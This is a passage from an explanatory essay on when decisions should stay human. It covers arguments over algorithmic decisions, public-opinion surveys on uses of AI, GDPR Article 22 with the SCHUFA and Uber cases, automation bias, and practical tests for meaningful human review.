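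Huq argues that Catherine Taylor's story is persuasive because readers see the one person whom a human rescued, but not the new mistakes that human reviewers make. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims and is wrong about 100 of them. Sixty of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and so do 240 of the 900 rightly refused, some of them dishonestly. If the reviewer decides 80% of each group's appeals correctly, she corrects 48 mistakes and makes 48 new ones. There are still 100 mistakes, and the agency has paid for 300 reviews. Huq expects money, education and social class to affect who appeals, so the corrections may not go to those who most need them. He would rather spend the money on testing and improving the system, because that helps everyone subject to its decisions.

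The result depends on the numbers in the example. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time would correct 57 mistakes and make 12 new ones. The first figure also somewhat understates how well appeals work, because a reviewer needs little skill to spot a mistake when the person can show that the file contains somebody else's criminal record.

Cox disputes the first step because it assumes that people know what "better" means. Engineers usually have to give a machine a fixed objective. If they build in the view that is 60% likely to be right, the machine may detain everyone like the man in the earlier example, with no allowance for the 40% chance that this is a grave wrong. A human can stay uncertain and take the stakes into account. Cox's objection would be weaker against a machine that could also do this, because the objection is to fixing the objective in advance.

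Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that bad human decisions don't show that machines will do better, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Virginia Eubanks, who studies automated welfare systems, says that treating human decisions as unknowable gives up on people's commitment to understand each other (quoted in Carrigan, 2019, *Humans as blackboxes, machines as transparent*). Huq answers that more room for empathy is also more room for bias, and that one system is easier to fix than thousands of officials. He may be right about large welfare programmes, but a central system gets fixed only if somebody notices the fault and wants to correct it.

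Huq's position is more limited than his title suggests. It covers decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, which excludes many questions that courts settle at trial. He also accepts that someone might have a legitimate complaint if an algorithm decided a matter of normative reasoning, which puts him close to Robbins on that point. He has strong evidence against having a person recheck every prediction, but much weaker evidence against letting people decide how to act on the predictions.

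### Parole, a tumour and a eulogy

The arguments give different results for different decisions. In the table, "human-only" means a strictly human-only task and "reserved" means a reserved decision.

| Argument | Holds for a flawless machine? | Parole | Tumour diagnosis | Eulogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar cases | No | Reserved for now | Reserved for now | Neither |
| Unchecked judgements | Partly | Human-only for the value judgement | Neither | Human-only for the value judgement |
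| Lost skills | Only for moral skills | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Responsibility gap | Not in its original form | Reserved for now | Neither | Neither |
| Dignity | Yes | Reserved | Neither | Neither |
| Power over citizens | Yes | Reserved | Neither | Neither |
| Mercy and care | Yes | Reserved | Neither | Human-only |

A parole board has to predict what a prisoner will do and then decide whether to release him. Suppose a well-calibrated tool gives each of 100 prisoners a 10% risk of committing a violent crime within a year if released. Keeping them all in prison for that year would prevent about ten people from committing such crimes, but it would also imprison about 90 who would not have committed one. The risk estimates don't determine whether preventing those crimes justifies holding the other 90.

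The prediction itself also involves a value judgement. Huq points out that the common measures of false alarms can't all be equal across racial groups, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept. A flawless predictor would remove this problem and pick out the ten dangerous prisoners. The board would still have to decide whether the state may hold them for crimes they haven't committed, and whether it may do the same to someone who would go on to shoplift.

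Parole should therefore be a reserved decision. Making it strictly human-only would discard information that could protect both prisoners and victims. If the board wrongly holds 30 more prisoners than the software would, each for a year, those prisoners lose a total of 30 years of liberty for the sake of the right to a human decision. Defenders of that right have to accept some loss of this kind, and most would presumably stop defending it before the loss reached 3,000 years.

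A parole board could reduce the drawbacks of keeping decisions human by letting software approve the clearest low-risk releases and leaving every refusal to its members. The arguments about dignity and state power apply much less to releasing someone. Victims might still object, and Susienka recognises that judges have duties of respect to them too.

Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, distinguishes questions of fact from questions of judgement. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, and he thinks anyone would choose an AI that was demonstrably better at answering it. He compares this with chess, where a good player with a good computer could for a while beat either one alone, but the best computer now wins on its own. If diagnosis goes the same way, some patients will die because a doctor insisted on the final word.

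A doctor should check an AI's results wherever this catches more errors than it causes. This argument is about accuracy, so it applies only while the doctor's checks help. Even a factual task like detecting cancer involves some judgement, because a more sensitive test misses fewer cancers but sends more healthy people for biopsies. People can settle that trade-off in advance, without a doctor overruling the result in each case.

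Susienka counts doctors among those who owe people a human decision. Her argument is convincing for what follows the diagnosis, such as telling a woman that she has cancer and discussing whether to operate. The patient decides whether to have the operation, so a doctor who makes that decision for her in the name of human control misunderstands the purpose of that control.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to write the eulogy for her father, and the result is accurate, moving and better than she could have written. If the other mourners found out, some would feel cheated, because they had taken the speech as a sign that she had spent time thinking about him. A flawless chatbot would make this worse, because its eulogy would be harder to tell from one she had spent a week writing.

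People accept eulogies from priests and celebrants who never met the dead person, but everyone in the room knows this, and a good celebrant first asks the family what to say. A daughter writing her father's eulogy could likewise use AI to check dates or fix her grammar without losing much, but she alone should decide what he meant to her. No law should enforce this, since nobody could check who had done the thinking, and a daughter too upset to write may badly need the help.

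## Which uses the public finds unacceptable

Many people would object to a machine that sentences criminals, though few have read a philosophical argument about AI and human dignity. Surveys now measure such objections to hundreds of uses of AI. The results help predict which uses people will resist, but it is harder to say when an unpopular use should be illegal.

### One hundred applications

For *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (2025), Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues surveyed 589 Americans on 100 things that people or organisations might do with AI, or to it. The sample was representative of the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant rated 12 items, either all personal (such as following an AI's dietary advice) or all organisational (such as letting AI set pay), so each item got about 70 ratings.

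Participants first reported their experience with each item. They then ticked any of five qualities they thought applied: it is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. Finally, they rated the item from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral.

| Use of AI | Average rating | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Less accountable |
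|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 38% | 62% | 64% |
| Criminal sentencing without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 26% | 97% | 12% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 29% | 41% | 46% | 72% |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 68% |
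| Deciding who can get government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 51% | 21% | 20% | 60% |
| Predicting and preventing crimes | 4.00 | 63% | 56% | 21% | 38% | 27% |
| Customer service without humans | 5.12 | 22% | 67% | 9% | 25% | 55% |
| Detecting fraud in financial transactions | 5.60 | 33% | 67% | 3% | 17% | 21% |
| Daily office tasks | 5.88 | 15% | 76% | 8% | 8% | 34% |

Participants rated nuclear launch decisions the least acceptable of all 100 items. They rated thanking an AI assistant, one of 20 items about how people treat AI, the most acceptable (6.01). They also found it fairly acceptable to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing (5.24). Office tasks had the highest rating among the things people use AI for.

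Two uses can be equally unpopular for different reasons. Participants rated AI sentencing and a romance with a robot almost equally low, but 91% called AI sentencing risky. Fewer than half saw a risk in the romance, though nearly everyone called it unnatural.

### How well the five qualities predict the ratings

Eriksson and colleagues tested whether the five qualities could predict an item's average rating. They left out one item at a time, fitted a formula to the other 99 and used it to predict the missing rating. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation between items, far above the 50% target they had set in advance. When the formula included only risk and benefit, the figure fell to 69.6%.

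They also fitted separate formulas for personal and organisational uses. The one for organisational uses starts at 5.92 and adjusts for the share of people who ticked each quality. For AI sentencing it gives:

5.92 − (1.64 × 0.91 for risk) + (1.05 × 0.20 for benefit) − (2.27 × 0.39 for dishonesty) − (2.62 × 0.50 for unnaturalness) − (0.99 × 0.62 for reduced accountability) = 1.83

The actual average was 1.85. If nobody had thought AI sentencing risky, the same formula would give 3.32, which is still on the unacceptable side of neutral. This suggests a safer system would not be enough to make people accept it. The conclusion is tentative because the formula describes differences between uses, and people who stopped seeing a risk might also see more benefit.

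Benefit has by far the largest weight for personal uses (2.72), but its weight for organisational uses is smaller and not statistically significant. Reduced accountability has a clear effect only for organisational uses, which makes sense because someone who uses AI for a personal task, such as ordering groceries, isn't accountable to anyone else for it.

The 91.4% may overstate how well the theory works, because the same people ticked the qualities and rated the items. Someone who dislikes an idea may tick "risky" to justify the dislike. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues split people by whether they accepted or rejected an item, then averaged the two groups' views of its qualities. These averages predicted 46.6% of the variation. That figure is probably too low, because very few people accept items like AI nuclear launch decisions, which makes that group's average unreliable. The two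 groups broadly agreed about which items were risky, but hardly at all about which were beneficial.

### Averages and individuals

Predicting the average rating of an application is much easier than predicting what one person thinks of it. Differences between applications accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in single ratings, so even a perfect forecast of every average would leave nearly two-thirds of that variation unexplained. The rest came from differences between people and from chance, which mostly cancel out in an average of 70 ratings. According to the paper's abstract, the five qualities also predict individual judgements, but the results section gives no figure for this.

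An average can also hide disagreement. Crime prediction scored exactly 4.00, which could mean that most people were indifferent or that half were strongly in favour and half strongly against. A police chief who assumed people were indifferent might face strong opposition.

### Benefit and risk in Germany

*Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany. Each participant judged 15 of 71 short statements about what AI will do within ten years, such as "determines warfare". They rated how likely, risky and useful each development was, and whether it was positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100% to +100%.

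Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.5% of the differences in overall value between the statements. Benefit had the larger weight, at 0.672 against −0.490 for risk. The perceived likelihood of a development made no significant difference.

Part of this close fit may come from the questions. "Useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing to many people, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.90. Many of the statements describe results that hardly anyone could dislike, such as "improves our health". Eriksson and colleagues instead asked about human decisions to use AI, and they think this is why dishonesty and unnaturalness added so much to their predictions.

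In the study's 2024 preprint, only 16 of the 71 statements got a positive average rating. Participants were fairly positive about AI that makes medical diagnoses (+16.0%) but negative about AI that decides on treatments (−15.1%). They disliked the idea of AI making political decisions (−50.2%), deciding on hiring and firing (−45.5%) or administering justice (−43.3%). When asked to choose the most important aim for governing AI, 45.3% picked human control and supervision. Transparency came second with 13.0%.

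A lack of expertise doesn't seem to explain much of this. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares ordinary Germans with academic AI experts. The two groups differed on every dimension, but generally only slightly.

Views may vary more between countries. For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues gave the 71 statements to 60 people from China and 52 from Germany. The average rating was about +20% among the Chinese participants and about −12% among the Germans. The Chinese participants also gave risk and benefit almost equal weight, while the Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk. But the researchers recruited people through their own social networks, and only about a dozen people in each group rated any one statement. The study is enough reason not to assume that German attitudes hold everywhere,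 but it is weak evidence about China as a whole.

### Jobs that people want to keep human

In a 2025 study, Simon Friis and James Riley tested whether people would change their minds if AI got better, which neither of the larger surveys did. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises the study. Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Each person read descriptions of ten occupations and said whether AI should assist the workers or replace them, given what it can do now. They then answered again for an imaginary AI that outperforms humans in the job's core tasks at a much lower cost.

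The share of occupations that a majority supported automating rose from 30% with current AI to 58% with the imaginary AI. Much of the resistance therefore seems to be about performance, and might fade as AI improves.

To find resistance in principle, Friis and Riley asked people how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that they would feel betrayed to learn that workers in a given occupation used AI or had been replaced by it. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) explains that an occupation counted as morally repugnant to automate if its average score, allowing for sampling error, was clearly above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, permissible if it was clearly below, and ambivalent otherwise. About 12% of occupations were in the repugnant group, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. The permissible group included clerks and data-entry workers.

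Even if the 58% and the 12% don't overlap, about 30% of occupations are in neither group. For these jobs, most people didn't support replacing workers with better and cheaper AI, but they didn't clearly find it repugnant either. They may have been worried about unemployment, or they may not have believed AI could be better and cheaper. It is harder to say what it would mean for AI to outperform a priest than to outperform a clerk at typing. Each occupation had only about 25 raters, so some are probably in the wrong group.

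A job title covers many tasks, and people may object to AI doing only some of them. The Harvard summary lists fraud examiners among the occupations where people reject AI that could do the work, but Eriksson's participants were happy for AI to detect fraud in financial transactions. Someone who holds both views could want software to flag a payment and a person to question the suspect. Downes and colleagues found that academics and communications staff drew such lines within their own jobs. One lecturer would let AI suggest the key points for a lecture but not write the whole thing.

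### Moral decisions and moral advice

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported a more general aversion before the current generation of AI. Its nine studies covered decisions in medicine, law, the military and driving. People disliked machines making these decisions even when the results were good. Some attempts to reduce the aversion showed promise, including limiting the machine to giving advice, but the aversion was hard to eliminate. Bigman and Gray had expected morality to differ from other fields because people's moral convictions are strong and rooted in emotion.

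People can also distrust advice from a machine. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with 2,604 participants, who were especially wary of AI advisers that used utilitarian reasoning, which favors whatever does the most good overall. An accurate adviser may therefore still be unwelcome if people dislike how it reasons.

In an experiment with 302 people, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that participants were more willing to let AI check whether others follow moral rules than to let it make moral decisions. Of those asked about checking, 35% mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those asked about deciding. More than half of the second group mentioned that every moral situation is unique. On this evidence, a benefits office might meet less resistance if it used software to look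 for unfair decisions by caseworkers than if the software made the decisions.

### Wording and familiarity

Small changes in a question can greatly affect the answers. German respondents liked AI as a conversation partner in elderly care (+18.1%), one of their three favourite statements. American respondents gave only 2.82 out of 7 to *relying* on a *robot* to care for an elderly parent, including personal hygiene. The two countries may well agree, since people can welcome a machine that talks with an elderly parent without wanting it to handle washing.

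Many of the least popular items in the US survey also contain the words "without human review" or "relying on AI". People who reject them are rejecting full automation, and might accept a decision that a human makes with AI advice. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a representative survey in Switzerland, avoids this problem by offering four choices: a human decides alone, a human decides with AI assistance, AI decides but a human can intervene, or AI decides alone.

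Agreement with a principle is also hard to interpret. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, asks whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone who agrees might still accept such decisions if the machine killed fewer civilians. The survey measures only agreement with the principle, and the paper says that testing whether objections depend on the consequences would require questions that vary them.

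All these surveys ask about brief, mostly hypothetical cases, so they record first reactions more than considered views. Experience may change those reactions. In the US survey, people with more experience of AI found it somewhat more acceptable overall (a correlation of 0.22), and the most familiar uses tended to be the most popular. But people who already like AI are more likely to try it, so the correlation doesn't show that experience changed anyone's mind. The Swiss researchers asked the same questions before and after the boom in generative AI, and acceptance fell, so developers can't count on people getting used to a product they dislike.

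### What public opinion can justify

The argument for giving these results political weight is strongest for decisions made by the state. People can't take a criminal trial to a competing court, and a court's authority depends partly on their accepting its right to judge them. If most people think a machine has no such right, victims and witnesses may stop cooperating, even if the machine's sentences are fairer than a judge's. This is a reason to leave sentencing to human judges whether or not the public's moral view is correct, but only for as long as people object to machines doing it.

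Majorities have often objected to things that later generations accept. In the 1950s most Americans disapproved of marriage between Black and white people, and opponents called it unnatural. Unnaturalness has the largest weight in Eriksson's formula for organisational uses, so this history is a serious problem for anyone who wants to turn the ratings into law. People who call a use unnatural may have a better reason for objecting, such as the wish to be judged by someone who understands what prison is like. If so, that reason should be part of the public argument, where others can dispute it.

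A low public rating isn't enough to decide what the law should be. AI sentencing and the robot romance are about equally unpopular, but the state imposes a sentence on someone who can't refuse it, while the romance mainly affects the adult who chose it. Other people's disgust is a poor reason to ban the romance, though evidence that the robot's maker exploits lonely customers would be a better one.

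Public approval doesn't make a use safe either. Someone who approves of AI fraud detection probably imagines a bank stopping a stolen card, not a parent losing childcare benefits over a missing signature. The people with the most at stake also have little influence on the average survey response. A sample that matches the population in sex, age and politics will include hardly any prisoners or asylum seekers, some of whom might prefer a machine to an official they have reason to fear.

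A government that wants to use AI against the wishes of most citizens should at least have to explain why, and leave the decision to an elected legislature. It would also learn more by asking people after they have heard the arguments, as in a deliberative poll. Eriksson and colleagues cite one on public-sector AI, in which people viewed AI more favourably for settling refugees than for deciding parole. In a poll on sentencing, the organisers could tell participants how many people each system would wrongly imprison and how many crimes it would fail to prevent, then ask which system they would accept.

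## What makes a decision a human one

Many of the uses that Americans rated least acceptable were decisions "without human review". European law has restricted such decisions for almost fifty years, but it is still hard to say how much a person must do before a decision counts as human.

### From a French court rule to Article 22

France's data protection law of January 1978 barred judges from basing a decision about someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces how the EU widened this rule. A 1995 directive gave people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, inside or outside a courtroom. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

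The article applies when a case meets three conditions.

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which can include profiling.
3. It has a legal effect on the person or "similarly significantly" affects them.

Refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement. Choosing which advertisement somebody sees usually has neither kind of effect.

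A company could evade the second condition by paying someone to click "approve" on every result. EU data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2017 guidelines, which require meaningful human involvement and don't accept a "token review". The authorities also read Article 22 as a general ban. Zwenne (2022) quotes the Dutch version of the guidelines, under which the ban applies whether or not the person affected takes action. This matters because people can't invoke a right they don't know about. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

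The ban does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An organisation may use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, in automated decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

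By default, Article 22 requires a person to make significant decisions, though software may advise. The exceptions allow a weaker arrangement in which software makes the decision and a person reviews it on request.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A loan applicant rejected by a bank asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that only the bank had made a decision.

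In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it (case C-634/21). Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced the score, would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA reached the score.

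Suppose a bank's staff sign every loan decision. If they refuse 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores after only glancing at the score, the score in effect determines the outcome. If they look at each applicant's income and savings and refuse 600, the score is one consideration among several. The Court did not set a percentage, so cases in between are uncertain. A high rate of agreement with the score isn't conclusive, because staff who refuse 990 applicants may have good evidence of their own that those people couldn't repay.

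A benefits agency could have the same problem. If its clerks confirm almost every fraud flag because they have no other information, a court could treat the flag as the decision, even if a clerk's name is on the letter.

### Uber's automated deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. A driver with a deactivated account can't earn money through Uber.

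The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. It investigated events between 2018 and 2022 and found three kinds of automated deactivation.

| Reason | Length | Uber's reply |
|---|---|---|
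| Suspected fraud | Temporary | Usually brief, and never permanent without human review |
| Low customer ratings | Temporary | – |
| Persistently low customer ratings | Permanent | Uber never automated permanent deactivations |

Uber's systems flagged drivers for suspected fraud when, for example, they appeared to have taken a detour to raise the fare or accepted a trip without meaning to complete it. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in all three kinds of deactivation.

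The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber broke the ban in Article 22 and also broke Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. The Article 22 breach did not depend on whether the software was right about the drivers, so an automatic suspension can be unlawful even if the driver did take the detour.

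The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, which makes the fine about 1.85% of turnover and 46% of the maximum. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that it is the second-largest GDPR fine so far. The largest is a €1.2 billion fine against Meta.

Uber called the fine disproportionate, arguing that few drivers were affected and that in 2021 it had deactivated 126 in Europe because of low ratings. The fine per affected driver must be lower than the €6.5 million or so that this number implies, because the 126 cover only one of the five years and leave out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total, so it is hard for outsiders to judge Uber's complaint.

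In ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber says that the authority examined policies the company had dropped years ago, and that drivers can now appeal and get a human review. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling. The dispute over permanent deactivations is about facts, so the appeal may settle it.

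Dutch courts had already dealt with similar complaints. In 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver whom it had dismissed through an automated process, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* (2021). In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissals the company said they had reviewed. Later that year a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties in a dispute over the transparency of automated dismissals, according to the Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

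Uber has a reasonable argument for suspending drivers quickly, because a driver who cheats passengers can keep doing so while the case waits in a queue. But a platform could have staff on call to confirm a suspension within an hour. The argument also doesn't apply to low ratings, which build up over weeks.

### The UK's new rules

The UK, by contrast, has relaxed its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced the British version of Article 22. Rijo explains that organisations may now automate significant decisions that don't use sensitive data, as long as they provide safeguards. These include telling people about the decision and letting them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention.

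Suppose a French and a British supermarket chain both let software reject job applicants based on their CVs. The French chain needs one of the three exceptions. Consent is doubtful because an applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse, and necessity is hard to argue when staff could read the CVs. The British chain doesn't need an exception if it keeps sensitive data out of the process. Its applicants can ask for a person to intervene after a rejection, but have no general right to have one involved before it.

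The British rules are cheaper to follow, and a company might spend the savings on a better system. Their weakness is that they rely on the applicant to act. The British chain still has to know what counts as a human decision, because it owes the applicant the safeguards only if nobody was meaningfully involved in making the decision.

### The EU's proposed rewrite

The EU may loosen its own rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). According to PPC Land, these would turn the article from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. They would also make the contract exception easier to use. On a strict reading of the current exception, automation isn't "necessary" for a contract if a person could make the decision. Under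 the proposal, organisations could automate it anyway.

The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, has accepted only part of this. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council draft appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. A June draft, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still describes the article as a right, but its explanatory text also keeps the point that a decision can be automated even when a human is available to make it.

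The governments failed to approve a position that month and left the matter to the incoming Irish presidency, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*. They agreed on a position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The two institutions can start negotiating only after the Parliament settles its position, so Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

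If the October position keeps the June wording, the main effect would be on contracts. A phone company could let software refuse customers even though its staff could check them by hand. The customers could still ask for a human afterwards, so for these decisions EU law would come close to the British rules. Under that wording, Uber could have argued more easily that automatic suspensions were necessary for its contracts with drivers, though it would still have had to inform the drivers properly.

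### Why reviewers miss mistakes

All these rules assume that a human reviewer improves the decision. That depends on whether the reviewer notices mistakes. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, makes reviewers less likely to notice them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, and showed them suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

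If a system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who checks its work thoroughly finds nothing wrong in 19 cases out of 20. It is natural to start checking less, and laziness is probably not the main reason. A reviewer may also trust a bad system if she never learns how her cases turned out. Someone who confirms fraud flags but never hears about the appeals can't discover that most of the flags are false.

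The imaginary fraud detector described earlier flagged 950 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. A reviewer who overturns half of the 4,950 false flags still leaves 2,475 honest people accused. Even if she confirms all 950 correct flags, only 28% of the remaining accusations are true (950 out of 3,425). Her review is well worth paying for because it spares the other 2,475 honest people an accusation, but the agency can't treat an accusation as reliable just because a human has reviewed it.

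In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting a system's errors and correcting its biases. He also argues that the policies make faulty systems look legitimate, since an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human in charge.

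Green would require an agency to justify using any algorithm for a decision, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review and reject the plan. This would have been a good way to stop Michigan's fraud program before it accused anyone. Agencies would still need reviewers, because people consulted about the plan couldn't discover that one claimant's file contains somebody else's earnings.

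### People and AI together

The most comprehensive evidence on combining people and AI comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 106 experiments. The combinations did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, a fairly small loss.

The average combines tasks that people did better than the AI, where adding the AI improved the results, with tasks that the AI did better, where adding people made the results worse. In one experiment, people identified bird species correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%.

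A plausible explanation is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they were often wrong when they overruled the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text.

The experiments in this analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has become far better since then, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. In tasks like the hotel reviews, a human reviewer will tend to lower accuracy, so the argument for having one must rest on something else, such as the dignity of the person affected. That argument still requires the reviewer to consider the case properly.

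*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a 2025 experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI critically. The doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model, and half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. That half scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound. The training did not fully protect them, although they must have caught some of the errors, since copying all of them would have lowered their scores further.

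In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job applicants of different races. People who had no AI advice, or unbiased advice, chose applicants of each race about equally often. When the AI strongly favoured one race, participants followed its advice in up to 90% of cases.

The applicants in that experiment were equally qualified, so no single choice was a mistake, and a careful reviewer looking at one pair of CVs would see nothing to correct. Somebody has to compare hundreds of decisions to find this sort of bias, so reviewing individual cases can't replace statistical checks on the whole system.

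### Five tests of a real decision

The law's word "meaningful" and these experiments suggest five practical tests for whether a person really decides.

1. *Authority to refuse.* The person must be able to reject the system's result without asking permission or suffering for it. The Dutch data protection authority made this point in draft guidance in 2025, which adds that assessors must actually use their authority when a case calls for it. Nevada's plan to investigate cases in which a referee disagreed with the AI would weaken this authority, because agreeing would always be the safer choice.
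2. *Time.* At five minutes each, the 5,900 flags in the fraud example take 492 hours, less than a third of one employee's working year. At 45 minutes each, they take 4,425 hours, or almost three employees. If the agency can't afford that, it should flag fewer claims.
3. *Independent information.* The person needs evidence that the system didn't produce or select. The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims were not told why the model had picked them, and the judge in Robert Dillon's case allegedly never saw the contradictory face matches.
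4. *Competence.* The person must be good enough at the task to recognise a wrong answer, and must know what kinds of mistakes the system makes.
5. *Responsibility for the result.* The person should have to give reasons of her own and answer for them. "The system recommended it" isn't a reason of her own.

A decision should pass all five tests, because doing well on one doesn't make up for failing another. For example, unlimited time doesn't help a clerk who isn't allowed to say no. Holding a reviewer responsible is unfair unless the other four tests are met, because she would take the blame for a system she couldn't control.

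The order in which reviewers see the file and the AI's score also matters. Reviewers who read the file and write down a provisional view first have something to compare the score with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think*. The designs reduced overreliance on AI, but the ones that reduced it most were also the least popular. An agency that lets its staff choose the most convenient design may therefore get the least careful review.

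Suppose Uber had asked an employee to confirm each permanent deactivation, and she saw only the driver's average rating and a red button. She would have no independent information and no power to refuse, so the software would still be making the decision. If she could also read the passengers' comments, hear the driver's side and keep the account open, she would be making a real decision, even if she usually agreed with the software.

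### How often reviewers overrule the system

Regulators sometimes treat the share of results that reviewers overturn as evidence of whether the review is real. This share is easy to count and informative, but it can mislead. The next table shows four reviewers who each handle all 5,900 flags from the fraud example.

| Reviewer | Flags overturned | Honest people still accused | Frauds confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
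| Confirms everything | 0% | 4,950 | 950 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 2,475 | 475 |
| Careful but misses some errors | 50% | 2,000 | 950 |
| Never wrong | 84% | 0 | 950 |

Because 84% of the flags here are false, an overturn rate near zero would show that the reviewer was missing most of the false ones. If 99% of the flags were right, a perfect reviewer would overturn only 1%, so a low rate would not be evidence of poor review. A high rate isn't necessarily good either. The coin-tosser overturns as many flags as the careful reviewer, but lets half the flagged frauds through and accuses 475 more honest people.

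Setting a target for the share of results that staff overturn makes that share a worse measure. If managers require at least 10%, a busy reviewer can meet the target by overturning every tenth case.

The rate becomes useful once the agency knows the right answers for some of the claims. It could mix 100 claims it knows are honest and 100 it knows are fraudulent into the pile, without telling the reviewers which they are. A good reviewer would clear most of the honest claims and very few of the fraudulent ones, while someone tossing a coin would clear about half of each. The agency can also track the rate over time, and if it falls from 40% to 5% in a year while the software stays the same, the reviewers have probably stopped examining the claims.

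### Article 14 of the AI Act

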